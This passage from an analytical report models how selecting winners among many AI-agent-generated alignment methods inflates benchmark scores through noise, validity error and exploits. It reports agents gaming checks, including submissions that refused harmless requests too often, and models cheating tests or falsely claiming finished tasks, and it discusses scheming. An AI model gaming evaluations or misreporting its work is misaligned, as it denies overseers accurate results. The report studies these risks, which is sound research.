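The formula for the expected maximum assumes independent candidates, but agents tend to try variations on one idea. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

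Chen and colleagues measured this narrowing in a separate experiment on jailbreaks. They sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy of each stretch of 11 methods, which measures how evenly the methods were spread over the families. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally common families, so the maximum of 3 bits means all eight were equally common. By the second half of the runs, the entropy was about 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 families. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea to start from raised the initial entropy from 1.5 bits to 1.9, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

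Some searches narrow less than this. In the main study, the agents working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. Wen and colleagues found that assigning each of nine agents its own research direction prevented the collapse and produced a higher final score.

To see how narrowing affects the gap, suppose the scores of any two methods have correlation ρ. The part of the score that all methods share can't affect which one scores highest, so the expected maximum falls from κ_n to √(1 − ρ)·κ_n. The *effective number* of candidates is the number of independent ones that would give the same expected maximum.

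| Methods tried | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 | Effective number if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 190 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 |

Nobody has measured ρ for a safety search. If it is 0.5, the bell-curve divergences are 29% smaller than the formulas predict. However, an error that all the methods share still adds to the winner's gap. Using similar methods therefore reduces the inflation from selection but increases the risk that the whole search is wrong in the same way.

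More agents do not necessarily produce more independent candidates either. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier describes them as reliable checkers with few new ideas.

### Projected divergence from 100 to a million candidates

The projections below are this report's own calculation, based on the formulas from the earlier sections. All the inputs are assumptions:

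- The average method really passes 80% of items, and real pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points.
- The benchmark has 200 items, so sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 points.
- Where there is validity error, it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points and is independent of real quality.
- Where there are exploits, they make up 0.1% of candidates, score 99%, really pass 60%, and always win if the pool contains one. There is no other validity error.
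- Candidates are independent, so the first column is the effective number.

| Candidates | Noise only | Noise and validity error | Validity error, unlimited items | Noise and rare exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 39.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.8 | 39.0 |

*Average divergence of the winner, in percentage points.*

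Under the three bell-curve models, searching 10,000 times as many candidates roughly doubles the gap.

With rare exploits, the gap grows about fivefold, nearly all of it before 10,000 candidates. As before, the averages for smaller searches combine many small gaps with a few of 39 points. The winner's average real pass rate falls from 85.5% at 100 candidates to 71% at 1,000 and 60% at 10,000.

Under the same assumptions, the expected gap for the 340 submissions in Chen and colleagues' largest search is 4.8 points with noise only, 8.6 with validity error and 14.6 with exploits.

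### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The baseline is the model with noise and validity error at 150 candidates, where the gap is 7.8 points and the reliability is 0.48.

| Input changed | New value | Reliability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test size | 100 items | 0.39 | 10.3 |
| Test size | 800 items | 0.59 | 5.6 |
| Test size | unlimited | 0.64 | 4.8 |
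| Validity error (SD) | none | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| Validity error (SD) | 5 points | 0.33 | 12.5 |
| Exploit rate | 0.01% | 0.48 | 8.3 |
| Exploit rate | 0.1% | 0.48 | 12.2 |
| Exploit rate | 1% | 0.48 | 32.1 |

*The reliability in the exploit rows is for the ordinary methods.*

The exploit rate matters most, and its importance grows with the size of the search. A rate of 0.01% adds half a point to the average gap at 150 candidates, but at 10,000 it raises the gap from 11.4 to 28.8 points. Reliability comes next, because the gap is the winner's lead multiplied by one minus the reliability. The number of candidates matters least if there are no exploits. Going from 150 to 1,500 adds 2.1 points, which is less than halving the test size adds.

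Unfortunately, developers know these inputs in roughly the reverse order. They know the test size exactly and can count the candidates, but they can only guess at the validity error and the exploit rate.

The search on the 72-billion-parameter model provides the closest thing to a measurement of the exploit rate. Twelve of its 227 submissions, or 5.3%, outscored the eventual winner but failed at least one check, and all twelve refused too many harmless requests. At that rate, a pool of 13 independent candidates would have an even chance of containing at least one such submission, and a pool of 100 would almost certainly contain one. The submissions were not independent, and some of their extra score may reflect real safety. But the agents knew about the refusal check and had a reason to avoid failing it, so the rate might otherwise have been higher. The figure also applies only to a flaw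 that Chen and colleagues had anticipated, while the winner's score depends on the rate of flaws that no check covers.

### When scores reach the ceiling

The bell-curve formulas don't cap pass rates at 100%. With validity error included, they give the winner a score of 102% at only 10,000 candidates.

The gaps are smaller if pass rates follow a Beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1, with the same mean and spread as before. With noise only, the divergence is 3.6 points for 100 candidates, 4.9 for 10,000 and 5.7 for a million. Adding validity error, and still assuming that 64% of a method's long-run lead on the benchmark is real, raises these figures to 6.3, 8.4 and 9.5.

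These gaps also have an upper limit. The methods average 80%, so the winner can't beat the average by more than 20 points. With noise only, about a third of that lead is luck, so the average gap can't exceed 6.6 points. With validity error, the limit is 10.3 points.

If the average method is already good, many candidates can reach a perfect score. Suppose the average pass rate is 95%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 1.5% of methods then pass all 200 items, so a search of 1,000 ends with about 15 methods tied at 100%. Their average real pass rate is 99.0%. Trying more methods adds more ties at 100%, but the gap stays at about one point.

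A ceiling on scores can also reduce the damage exploits do. If 0.1% of methods are exploits that score 100%, they make up only 6% of the perfect scores in this example, so a random choice among the tied methods would usually pick an honest one. The average gap would be 3.4 points, however many methods the agents tried. In the projections, honest methods can't reach the top score, so the exploit is always selected.

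Developers therefore face a trade-off. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90%, to leave room for improvement, but when honest methods can't reach the top score, an exploit has more room to outscore them. If methods tie, the team can choose among them with a second benchmark, which helps if that benchmark does not have the same flaw.

A leaderboard that stops rising hasn't necessarily reached a ceiling. The winning submission came 41 submissions before the end of the search on the 32-billion-parameter model and 112 before the end on the 72-billion one. If all submissions were independent draws from one distribution, the chance of no new record in the last m of n submissions would be (n − m)/n, which is 88% for the first search and 51% for the second. Luck alone would therefore often produce stalls this long.

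### Why researchers expect different amounts of divergence

When researchers disagree about automated alignment research, it is mostly about validity error, exploits, and whether anyone would notice them, and rarely about the number of experiments.

Chen and colleagues conclude that automating alignment research on "well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term". They argue that for these failures, a benchmark determines whether a fix works, so errors can't get through because of flawed human judgement. In the terms of the projections, they expect several benchmarks and a set of checks to keep validity error small and exploits rare. They limit the claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

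They also expect harder failures to slow the search, because some may appear only when an agent works for days and may take many long runs to observe. But a smaller search is not necessarily more trustworthy. If a team tried only 20 methods and tested each with 25 long runs, the noise-only model would give a gap of 13 points, about three times the gap for 150 methods tested on 200 items.

Wen and colleagues say that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents can't yet do this reliably. According to the Russian account, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models.

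Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect larger errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes *crisp* tasks, which have clear success criteria, from *fuzzy* ones, which don't. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a test result implies about a model's behaviour in the world. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistakes that reviewers miss, but in alignment those mistakes could go unnoticed until a misaligned model is deployed.

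This warning does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues, since the dispute is about how many tasks are really crisp. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming looks crisp but involves many judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation. The audits in the August study left many of those judgements to a Claude model, so the shared blind spots discussed earlier could hide some of the validity error.

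Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Ten papers each triple the odds that the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is not scheming rise to about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same assumption and so count as one, the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance of scheming. A larger volume of research makes such dependence harder to find. The conclusion can be badly overconfident even if every individual result is correct. The projections above leave out this error because they cover one winner's score at a time.

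Others disagree about how well people can check alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so there is reason for similar optimism. On this view, ordinary scientific checking can find validity error. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that capabilities research can ultimately be checked against objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. If so, part of the validity error would remain whatever benchmark the developer used.

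Marklund and colleagues treat the optimizer's strength as the main variable. They note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective, but they expect an objective that stays fixed to become dangerous once an agent is capable enough. If so, the exploit rate in the projections would rise with the agents' ability, and results from today's agents would understate the gap for better ones.

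Evidence on how often agents cheat is mixed. The confirmed rate in the August study was only 2.4%, but Bowkis and colleagues cite much higher rates on tasks that can't be done honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29%. The agents in the August study could still find real improvements. When a long search runs out of them, its task starts to resemble the impossible ones, so cheating may become more common.
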